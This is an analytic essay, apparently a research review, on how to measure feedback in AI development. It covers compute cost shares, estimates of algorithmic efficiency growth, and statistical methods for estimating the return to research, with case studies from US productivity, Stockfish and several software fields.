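A company that can't buy all the compute it wants at the going price has not reached the point where an extra dollar would be equally productive spent on compute or on other inputs. Shortages were widespread in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of chips to "trying to buy drugs", and OpenAI describes a "compute-constrained world". The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's newest chips were turning to the four-year-old H100.

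When compute is rationed, its cost share understates its elasticity. Suppose the last dollar of compute adds twice as much research as the last dollar of pay. A compute cost share of 70% then corresponds to an elasticity of (2 × 0.7) ÷ (2 × 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.82. If compute is growing faster than staff, an analyst who uses 0.70 understates growth in research effort and overstates λ/β. The error disappears if compute and staff grow at the same rate.

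Rationing should distort the split between experiments and inference less, because a laboratory can move chips between them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence that chips move quickly. When new security rules in August restricted work on Astra, then its most capable model, the chips allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. The chips moved between training experiments, so this is only indirect evidence about the split between experiments and inference.

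The high chip prices that result from Nvidia's market power do not in themselves break the link between cost shares and elasticities. A laboratory facing a large mark-up buys fewer chips, until the last dollar spent on them is worth as much as the last dollar spent on pay. Market power does distort shares of value added, such as those Douglas and Verstyuk use, because the owners' monopoly profits count as a return to capital, which makes labour's elasticity look too small. It could also affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates, because they use rental prices even for companies that own chips. The costs of renting and owning should match in a competitive market. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the chip market is not competitive, but they cite an Epoch AI study that found similar results with either cost.

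When a handful of companies buy most of the supply of an input, their own orders push up its price. Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling spending may not double real inputs in this case. An analyst whose price index leaves out this increase will overstate growth in research effort and understate λ/β.

Large orders also distort cost shares when they raise prices. If renting 1% more chips raises the price of all of a company's chips by 0.5%, the last chip costs the company 1.5 times its listed price. The company will therefore rent fewer chips, and compute's cost share will understate its elasticity. But bidding for scarce researchers can also raise the pay of existing staff, which biases the shares in the opposite direction. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

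**Investing ahead of need.** Some companies rent chips or hire people before they have work for them. Measured research effort then rises before actual effort does, so estimates of λ/β are too low during the build-up and too high once the spare capacity comes into use. If most of the spare capacity is chips, compute's measured cost share is also too high, whereas rationing makes it too low.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that a company's spending shares are informative even if it doesn't minimise costs, because they reflect what its managers believe each input is worth. They call this a "revealed-preference bound". But managers can overestimate or underestimate an input's worth, so it's unclear whether the bound is upper or lower.

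Erdil and colleagues also note that the next researcher a company hires may be less productive than its average researcher. If a team of 100 hires 100 newcomers who are half as productive, its labour input rises by 50%, but its headcount doubles. Measuring research effort by headcount therefore overstates its growth and understates λ/β.

Spending data can correct this if pay follows productivity. Suppose the newcomers earn half as much as the original team. The wage bill rises by 50%, and dividing it by the unchanged pay for a fixed grade of researcher correctly gives a 50% rise in effort. Dividing it by average pay, which has fallen by 25%, gives the doubled headcount instead. Whitfill and Wu's wage series mixes average pay from company accounts with salaries for a fixed grade.

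**Larger experiments.** Operations may also be the wrong unit for experimental compute. If researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest one, each experiment needs more compute as training runs grow. Whitfill and Wu consider this possibility in an alternative model, which uses research compute divided by training compute as the input. If both triple, a laboratory can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. If staff also triples and researchers have a 30% share, research effort would grow only 1.4-fold instead of threefold, and the same record of algorithmic progress would imply a return to research 3.3 times as high. The choice of unit could matter more than any of the other errors, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right.

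### A 100-fold rise in coding inference

The 100-fold figure comes from OpenAI's product announcement *GPT‑5.6* (9 July 2026), in which the company cautions that such adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own. The figure measures how much the share of research compute used for coding inference grew over six months. Converting it into growth in research effort requires coding inference's share of research spending.

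This illustration assumes that coding inference ended the six months at 5% of research spending and that prices and all other inputs stayed constant. Its share must then have begun at about 0.05%. An analyst can multiply the logarithm of 100, which is 4.61, by the final share or by the average of the initial and final shares. An analyst can also divide the six months into tiny steps and update the share at each one. The table gives the contribution to log research effort for the 5% assumption and two alternatives.

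| Assumed final share of research spending | Using the final share | Using the average share | Updating continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **5%** | **0.23** | **0.12** | **0.05** |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The results differ because the weighted sum is exact only for small changes. If the final budget is $100 million, the first doubling of inference raises inference spending from $50,000 to $100,000, and the last raises it from $2.5 million to $5 million. Using the final share of 5% gives both doublings the same weight. The average share, about 2.5%, is usually a good approximation when shares change little, but here it still gives the first doubling dozens of times too much weight.

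Continuous updating weights each extra dollar of inference correctly. Subtracting the change in log prices from the change in log spending gives the same result in one step. The budget rose from $95.05 million to $100 million while prices stayed constant, so log research effort rose by 0.05.

If inference was still growing 100-fold every six months in July, the larger number, 0.23, is the amount per six months that it was then adding to log research effort. By comparison, inputs that triple each year add 0.55 in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer from OpenAI's figure that research effort is now growing much faster, but they leave this out of their calibration because the share is unknown and probably low. If the final share was 5%, they would be right about the pace in July, but the extra inference would have added little over the preceding six months as a whole.

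The result depends little on the 100-fold figure. OpenAI also reported that its internal use of tokens by AI agents grew about 22-fold over the same period. If inference compute had grown by that factor instead and still ended at a 5% share, continuous updating would again give 0.05. In both cases, inference's initial share is so small that the result depends almost entirely on its final share.

The 0.05 figure also leaves out improvements in the AI systems themselves. A laboratory facing constant prices would have little reason to increase inference 100-fold unless its models had become more useful. If a new model does twice as much research for the same computing cost, the gain shows up in neither spending nor the quantity of compute. It should be counted in the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability.

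OpenAI's later figures provide a rough check on the 5%. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Average use was therefore at least $940 (0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600). At a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 research staff and a research budget of $10 billion a year, 5% of the budget would be $1,000 per person per working day. But the programmer Simon Willison reads OpenAI's chart as showing median use of only about $150 a day in June. On these numbers, 5% looks plausible for August and probably too high for July.

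## Measuring algorithmic progress and its effect on capability

Analysts estimate algorithmic efficiency (A) as a residual, the part of a capability gain that growth in training compute (T) doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the Solow residual, the part of a country's economic growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Economists usually call that remainder productivity, but it also contains the effect of every input they failed to count, and the estimate of A likewise contains the effects of uncounted inputs.

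Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^25 operations and, a year later, another with 4 × 10^25. The first scores 130 on a capability index and the second 145. Suppose also that, with fixed algorithms, the index rises by 6.5 points whenever the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1.

1. Compute quadrupled, so its logarithm rose by 1.39.
2. With unchanged algorithms, the index would have risen by 6.5 × 1.39 = 9 points.
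3. It actually rose by 15 points, which leaves 6 for better algorithms.
4. With the old algorithms, gaining those 6 points would have taken a further rise of 6 ÷ 6.5 = 0.92 in log compute, or 2.5 times as much compute.

A has therefore risen 2.5-fold, but this result is very sensitive to the slope of 6.5. If the true slope were 4, the same two models would imply a 10.6-fold gain, and if it were 10, a gain of only 12%.

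### Early estimates

The oldest method doesn't need the slope because it compares models with the same score. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They warned that this might greatly understate progress, because a fixed score only captures gains made after a model first reached it, and the earlier work that made the score possible may have contributed far more.

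The estimated rate of progress also depends on the target score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image classification halved every 7.7 months (about threefold a year), while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months (roughly 250,000-fold a year). The second rate is implausible, which suggests that the method is unreliable near the frontier.

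*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation relates a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, to its number of parameters, its amount of training data and the year. A lower loss in later models with the same parameters and data counts as algorithmic progress. The estimated gain was 2.8-fold a year, usually rounded to 3, and 22,000-fold over the period. The estimate covers only pre-training, and the data end before reasoning models arrived, so it is better evidence about past progress than about current progress.

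### Estimates that include post-training

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike pre-training loss, this measure captures gains from post-training.

They find that a 1% rise in training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months, so its natural logarithm rose by about 1.19 a year. Dividing that by the elasticity of 0.454 gives 2.6, so effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold, algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. Their own calculation, which estimates compute growth from the same models, gives a factor of 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 37).

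*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses a broader measure of capability. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumes that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, each represented by a single number. Models can then be compared on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled version of this measure.

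Comparing models that a developer trained at different sizes with the same methods and data separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms. In three generations of Meta's Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of log compute. Subtracting this effect from the record of frontier models leaves a gain of 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives log growth of 1.77, or about sixfold a year.

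The range is 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because the slope is uncertain. Llama 3.1 has a slope of only 0.12, which implies 20-fold progress, while the two earlier generations imply 4-fold and 5-fold. Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate their slope partly from Llama 3.1, so the two studies are less independent than their different measures of capability suggest.

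Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Anson Ho, published in February 2026, of tenfold a year for the entire training process.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Some larger estimates instead measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute that later developers need to match an existing capability. In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimated this fall at 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

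Ho and colleagues checked their main result with a similar comparison. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability and looked for later models that reached the same band with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, depending on the band, with a median of about 10. They consider this method quite unreliable because each band contains at most a dozen models.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, partly because the first model to reach a capability rarely does so with the least compute possible. A later developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model then looks very efficient because its training compute doesn't include the large model's.

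| Estimate | Growth in A per year | Measure of capability | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | Pre-training loss | Models from 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) | Time horizon | Models in METR's data with known compute |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Benchmark index | Successive frontier models, without distilled ones |
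| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms at each date | 9-fold (3 to 40) | Benchmark index | Models with the highest capability for their compute |
| Ho (February 2026) | 10-fold | Entire training process | Not specific to one stage of training |
| Ho and colleagues, matched models | 10-fold (2 to 400) | Benchmark index | Later models with the first to reach a level |
| MIRI's Technical Governance Team | 16- to 60-fold | Catch-up | Later models with earlier ones of equal capability |

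The gap between the first row and the later ones partly reflects post-training, and the high figures at the bottom partly reflect catching up. The differences between 3.5, 6 and 10 are harder to interpret. All three figures are meant to cover more than pre-training, and each lies well inside the published ranges of the first two studies, so they may be consistent with one another.

Frontier and catch-up progress differ, though they would be equal if algorithmic efficiency were a single number that multiplied compute. The choice between them therefore depends on the question. Catch-up progress suits a forecast of how soon smaller companies can copy today's best model. Frontier estimates are more relevant to self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on how far a laboratory can raise its best model's capability without more training compute. Distilling that model into a cheaper one doesn't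 raise the best model's capability, though the cheaper copy might do useful research.

### Compute and time rose together

Suppose every developer quadruples its compute each year, and the capability index rises by 15 points each year. A slope of 6.5 with 6 points a year from algorithmic progress fits this record, and so does a slope of 10.8 with no algorithmic progress. As with λ and β, a longer record of steady growth would not distinguish between them. To do that, an analyst needs models that used different amounts of compute with the same algorithms, or different algorithms with the same compute.

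Developers differ in how much compute they use, but they don't choose the amount at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that they probably learn how good their algorithms are from small experiments before deciding on the size of a final run. If companies with better algorithms also use more data, a regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias could also go the other way, because a company with excellent algorithms may be able to beat its rivals with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one.

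Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and the unobserved quality of algorithms reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. The sizes of these errors depend on how much algorithms are assumed to vary between companies.

Controlled experiments put the exponent on data, which measures how quickly loss falls as data grows, at around 0.37, but the equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* has about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of calendar time divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If the correction applied to the whole estimate, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the original paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data, so 13%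 isn't a serious rival estimate. But even a study with hundreds of models can evidently get the split between algorithmic progress and scaling badly wrong.

Ho and colleagues show the bias in their own data. When they estimate the slope from all models together instead of within families, it rises from 0.168 to 0.22, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Estimated progress among frontier models then falls from sixfold to 2.7-fold a year. The confidence interval also narrows, to between 1.1 and 6.5, but only because the sample is larger, and it doesn't correct for the bias in the slope.

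Comparisons within a model family also have a weakness, because the balance between model size and training data can change along with compute. Whitfill and colleagues note that this happened with Llama 3, where Meta trained small and large models on the same amount of text. They adjust for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. A single slope then explains 95% of the variation within families, up from 91%.

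### What else ends up in the residual

Any input that raises capability without appearing in the compute estimate counts as algorithmic progress, including compute used to generate synthetic training data or train a larger "teacher" model. If this uncounted compute grows from 10% to 100% of the counted amount in a year, measured growth in A is 1.8 times too high. Ho and colleagues exclude known distilled models for this reason, but developers often don't disclose distillation. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models changes the central estimate only from sixfold to fivefold.

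Post-training causes a similar problem if the analyst counts only pre-training compute. Reasoning models cause another because they use more compute when answering. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Some of that gain comes from the extra compute used when answering, but an analyst who counts only training compute would attribute it to better algorithms.

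Better data may be the largest uncounted input. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, and report that there are hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data. In the growth model, only research effort (R) raises A, but a company can also raise A without discovering anything if it pays experts to write training examples. If the index of research effort leaves out payments for data, the model attributes gains from purchased data to researchers and their chips.

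### Progress at large and small scale

The two-model example assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with experiments on small language models.

They first took a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and reversed its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. They then compared the transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced after 2017. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

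Even including other studies' estimates for better data and other changes, the total progress at small scale was less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold. The researchers found the missing progress when they trained models of different sizes. Loss above a fixed minimum fell in proportion to compute^(−0.093) for transformers and compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs. These exponents imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

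Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers saves a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data contributes another 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contribute 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 operations it might be only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. (Cunningham and colleagues quote somewhat higher rates from the same work, 2.5-fold at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale.)

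The rate of progress then depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in the scaling exponents and found them negligible. This isn't necessarily a contradiction. If compute grows steadily, an advantage that increases with compute also increases steadily with time, so the two are easy to confuse in a regression on historical models.

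Cunningham and colleagues consider it "conclusively" shown that progress has favoured large scales. The evidence supports that direction, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 extrapolate far beyond them. If the true gap between the two exponents is within 25% of the measured value, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs than transformers.

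Most of the effect also comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Transformers with and without the tested improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089. The sixfold estimate from benchmark scores concerns recent models, which are nearly all transformers, so the switch can't explain it. Newer methods such as reinforcement learning may depend on scale too, but Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, and Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to check.

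### When compute stops growing

Scale matters for self-sustaining acceleration because the definition holds training compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T, because beyond that point the developer doesn't have enough compute to use them. In the invented history below, the developer starts with algorithms far ahead of its compute. An analyst who wrongly assumes that C = A × T would measure efficiency as C ÷ T.

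| Year | Training compute (T) | True A | Capability (C) | Measured efficiency (C ÷ T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,000 | 256 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 2,000 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 5 | 64 | 4,000 | 4,096 | 64 |

For three years, the analyst measures algorithmic efficiency quadrupling annually, although nobody has improved the algorithms. Then compute stops growing, and the algorithms start doubling in quality every year, perhaps because AI has taken over the research, but capability stays the same. A forecast based on the first three years would have predicted rapid progress from algorithms alone.

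Cunningham and colleagues also reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute, and so had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers (or AI systems doing research) would have a strong reason to look for such algorithms, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

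The reply is plausible, but the academic example also gives a reason to doubt it, because many researchers have had small budgets for years and the measured gains at small scale are still modest. But a frontier laboratory with a fixed budget would still have far more compute than those experiments used, and it might find plenty of improvements that work at its own scale. Historical data can't show how many, because frontier compute has never stopped growing for long. The same uncertainty affects forecasts of progress under slower compute growth.

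### From algorithms to capability

The remaining quantity is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues regress the ECI on the logarithm of training compute across models and find a slope of about 6.5. A doubling of compute corresponds to a rise of 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase to a rise of 15. One point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, corresponds to about 17% more compute.

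With capability defined as C = e^ECI, one extra ECI point raises the natural log of C by 1. The slope of ECI against the natural log of training compute is therefore the elasticity of capability to training compute. This relationship looks close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude of compute, so a single slope may be enough.

The exponential is an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't affect the feedback strength. Suppose one more ECI point raises research effort by 15%. The elasticity of research effort to capability is then about 0.15, and multiplying it by the slope of 6.5 gives 0.98. If capability is instead counted in tens of points, the slope falls to 0.65. Each unit then adds ten times as much to log research effort, so the elasticity rises to 1.5 and the product is still 0.98.

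Using 6.5 for algorithms as well as compute relies on the usual assumption that capability depends only on A × T. In the invented history, that assumption fails while compute is the constraint, because a 1% increase in T raises capability by 2% but a 1% increase in A has no effect. A regression on compute would give an elasticity of 2, when the correct value for algorithms is zero.

The slope may be too high even without this problem, because it comes from comparing models with different algorithms. In Ho and colleagues' data, such a comparison gave a slope 31% higher than a comparison within model families did. If the slope of 6.5 has the same bias, the true slope is about 5.

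If the slope is lower, algorithms account for more of the past gain in capability. In the two-model example, they account for 6 of the 15 points with a slope of 6.5, and 8.1 with a slope of 5. Their contribution in points equals the growth rate of A multiplied by the elasticity of capability to A. The feedback strength contains both factors, since the growth rate of A enters through the return to research. Correcting the slope from 6.5 to 5 would therefore make the feedback about a third stronger, with everything else fixed. Cunningham and colleagues take their threefold growth in A from a separate study, so changing only the slope in their calculation would instead make the feedback look about a quarter weaker.

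## The return to research: what growth rates and time series can show

A quick way to estimate the return to research (λ/β) is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) by the growth rate of research effort (R). Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimated for the entire training process, the result would be 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which would give 0.85. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for acceleration in a fully automated laboratory, and all depend on the assumption that the ratio of the growth rates equals the return to research.

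### Dividing the growth rates

In the Jones equation, the growth rate of A, written g_A, equals θ × R^λ × A^(−β). Taking logarithms and working out how each side changes over time gives:

rate of change of ln g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

During balanced growth the two terms on the right cancel, which makes g_A ÷ g_R equal to λ/β. At any other time, a second term remains:

g_A ÷ g_R = λ/β − (rate of change of ln g_A) ÷ (β × g_R)

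While research effort is growing, the ratio is therefore too low if progress is speeding up and too high if progress is slowing down.

Suppose a laboratory's true return to research is 1, and its research effort grew by 20% a year for decades and then began to triple each year. The table shows the estimate an analyst would get by dividing the growth of A by the growth of R in a single year after the change.

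| Year after the change | Estimate if λ = β = 0.5 | Estimate if λ = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Data from the first three years together would give a return of about 0.3 or 0.5. The estimate recovers faster in the right-hand column because the exponents are larger. Erdil and colleagues prove more generally that if effort rises continuously and λ is large enough, the ratio of average growth rates is close to λ/β even away from balanced growth. When λ is small, the ratio can be far from λ/β.

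The error can be large even over a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an economy-wide return of about 0.31 and fivefold annual growth in effective research effort for ten years. That multiplies effort by almost ten million, so the balanced-growth formula would predict a 150-fold rise in technology. Solving the equation numerically gives a rise of only about 50-fold, because technology hasn't caught up with the effort by the end of the decade.

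Cunningham and colleagues defend the ratio as a benchmark because algorithmic progress has historically been smooth and steady. They don't expect this to last if AI starts speeding up its own development, and they list measuring the return away from balanced growth as future work. The evidence for steadiness is also limited, because a study that estimates one average rate for a whole period can't show whether progress sped up within it.

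### Why four observations are the minimum

An analyst who doesn't want to assume balanced growth can fit the Jones equation itself. Erdil and colleagues first solve it for the change in A between two dates:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β × θ × (the sum of R^λ over the interval)

Each interval between two observations of A gives one such equation. With three unknowns (β, λ and θ), the analyst needs three intervals, and so at least four observations. The analyst must also know research effort throughout.

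In an invented example, efficiency starts at 1 and reaches 4, 9 and 25 after one, two and three years. Research effort is 1 in each of the first two years and 4 in the third.

1. Effort was the same in years one and two, so A^β must have risen by the same amount in both. This requires 4^β − 1 = 9^β − 4^β, which holds at β = 0.5, where both sides equal 1.
2. In the third year, A^0.5 rose from 3 to 5, twice the earlier amount, after effort had quadrupled. So 4^λ = 2, and λ = 0.5.
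3. The yearly rise of 1 at an effort of 1 means that β × θ = 1, so θ = 2.

Any value of λ would fit if the fourth observation were missing or if effort had stayed at 1 in the third year. In either case, the data would contain no evidence of how progress responds to effort.

Real progress also fluctuates randomly. The size of these fluctuations is another unknown, and estimating it requires at least one more interval. Even then the estimates would be very imprecise, so in practice an analyst needs far more data or some outside information.

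### Log-linear regression

With many observations, the simplest approach is a linear regression on the logarithm of the Jones equation:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β × ln A + λ × ln R + error

Standard software can estimate this in seconds. But the regression uses average effort in each interval, while the exact solution adds up R^λ. The two differ if effort varies a lot within an interval, so the observations have to be frequent unless the analyst already knows λ.

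The regression also assumes that luck multiplies the growth rate, so bad luck can slow progress but never stop or reverse it. That assumption fails for US productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983. A growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm, so the regression can't use those years. Lengthening the intervals until A rises in each one sometimes helps, but it makes average effort a worse approximation.

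Even with suitable data, the regression can't separate λ from β if A and R rise together. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the number of observations by (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between log A and log R, to get the effective number for estimating the exponents separately. In the best-known US data, ρ is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are equivalent to about three. This problem doesn't affect estimates of the ratio λ/β.

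### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood can handle more realistic kinds of luck. The analyst adds a random term to the Jones equation to represent luck, calculates how probable the recorded changes in A would be under each set of parameter values, and picks the set that makes them most probable. With enough data and the right random term, this is the most precise of the methods.

Choosing the random term is difficult, though. Each unit of research may have its own independent luck, which partly averages out, or all research at a given time may share the same luck. If λ = 1 and effort quadruples, expected progress quadruples in both cases, but the typical fluctuation doubles if luck is independent and quadruples if it is shared. Erdil and colleagues report that this seemingly minor choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and their ratio. They settle on a version in which fluctuations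 also shrink or grow with A in a mathematically natural way, and say that the choice should ultimately be based on the data.

They apply it to total factor productivity in the United States, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Their data come from Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which measures research effort as spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' estimate is 0.32, assuming λ = 1.

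Maximum likelihood gives λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. The return to research, λ/β, is about 0.25. Its standard error is 17.4, because dividing one imprecise estimate by another occasionally gives an enormous result. When Erdil and colleagues keep only the cases in which λ is positive, the standard error falls to 0.056.

That restriction matters because λ = 0 would mean that research effort has no effect on the rate of progress. A formal test can't rule this out (p = 0.13), and λ was negative in 6 of 100 refits to resampled data. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons. However, with an effective sample of about three observations, the test could easily miss a real effect, so this result isn't much evidence that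 λ is zero.

**Computer chess.** The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate the gain in playing strength from each new version, and they have measured the gain from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues use the second measurement to convert the gains from new versions into savings in computation, which gives 255 observations of A. They measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a platform where volunteers' computers try out proposed changes.

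A switch to neural networks in 2020 caused a sudden jump in efficiency, so the random term here has to allow for rare, large improvements. The estimates are λ = 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β = 0.48 (standard error 0.07). The ratio λ/β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so its true value could plausibly be slightly above 1.

Dividing the growth rates would have given a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. At those average rates, the fitted exponents imply that the growth rate of efficiency was falling by about 16% a year. Some of the efficiency growth came from an early burst of easy improvements, and using the simple ratio means attributing those gains to later testing.

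Unlike the US productivity data, the Stockfish data favour a model in which effort matters. The p-value for λ = 0 is 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted two models, one with λ = 0 and one with λ free to vary, to the first 80% of the data, a cut-off they chose so that this part would include the 2020 jump. The model with λ free to vary gave the remaining 20% about 16 times as high a probability as the other model did. The evidence is still modest, and volunteers may run more tests when chess programming looks promising, which could bias the estimate of λ in either direction.

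### Bayesian updating from a single growth rate

For most kinds of software, researchers know only an average rate of progress over a decade or two, which isn't enough data for regression or maximum likelihood. A Bayesian analysis can still produce an estimate because it starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst believes before seeing the data. It then uses the average rate to update that prior.

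Erdil and colleagues do this for four fields. Two are old branches of computer science: SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan subject to constraints. The others are computer vision and reinforcement learning, where they measure how much experience a system needs to learn a task. To measure research effort, they count the people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of publications.

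Their priors for λ and β are wide, each with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7. The implied prior for λ/β runs from 0.03 to 37.5. Updating on one growth rate narrows this range to 0.82–2.42 for computer vision.

Erdil and colleagues can learn a lot from a single observation because their prior also assumes that A and R typically grow together at rates whose ratio is close to λ/β, a pattern they observe in many fields. An observed growth rate then translates fairly directly into a return to research. Three of the four medians are within about 15% of the simple ratio of growth rates, so the method mostly adds an error range to that calculation. The random term allows only small, continuous fluctuations, and one observation is not enough to test whether that or any other part of the model fits.

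The table lists all six case studies. The uncertainty is a standard error in the first two rows and a 90% range in the rest.

| Field | Measure of research effort | λ | β | Return to research (λ/β) | Uncertainty | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | Spending divided by wages | 1.33 | 5.42 | 0.25 | 0.06, if λ > 0 | 0.27 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
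| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.48 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors | 2.14 | 0.65 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Software appears to have a much higher return to research than the economy as a whole, but it is much less clear whether that return is above 1. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it depends on a rough input. According to the source for that field, better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that algorithms improved at the traditional rate for computer chips, doubling every two years.

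Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, gives more weight to Stockfish than to the four fields with a single observation. It also warns that the threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI systems. The computer-vision estimate concerns training efficiency, and the reinforcement-learning estimate concerns how much experience the systems need. The research organisation Forethought nevertheless used the computer-vision figure as the starting point for an adjusted forecast.

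### Which research counts

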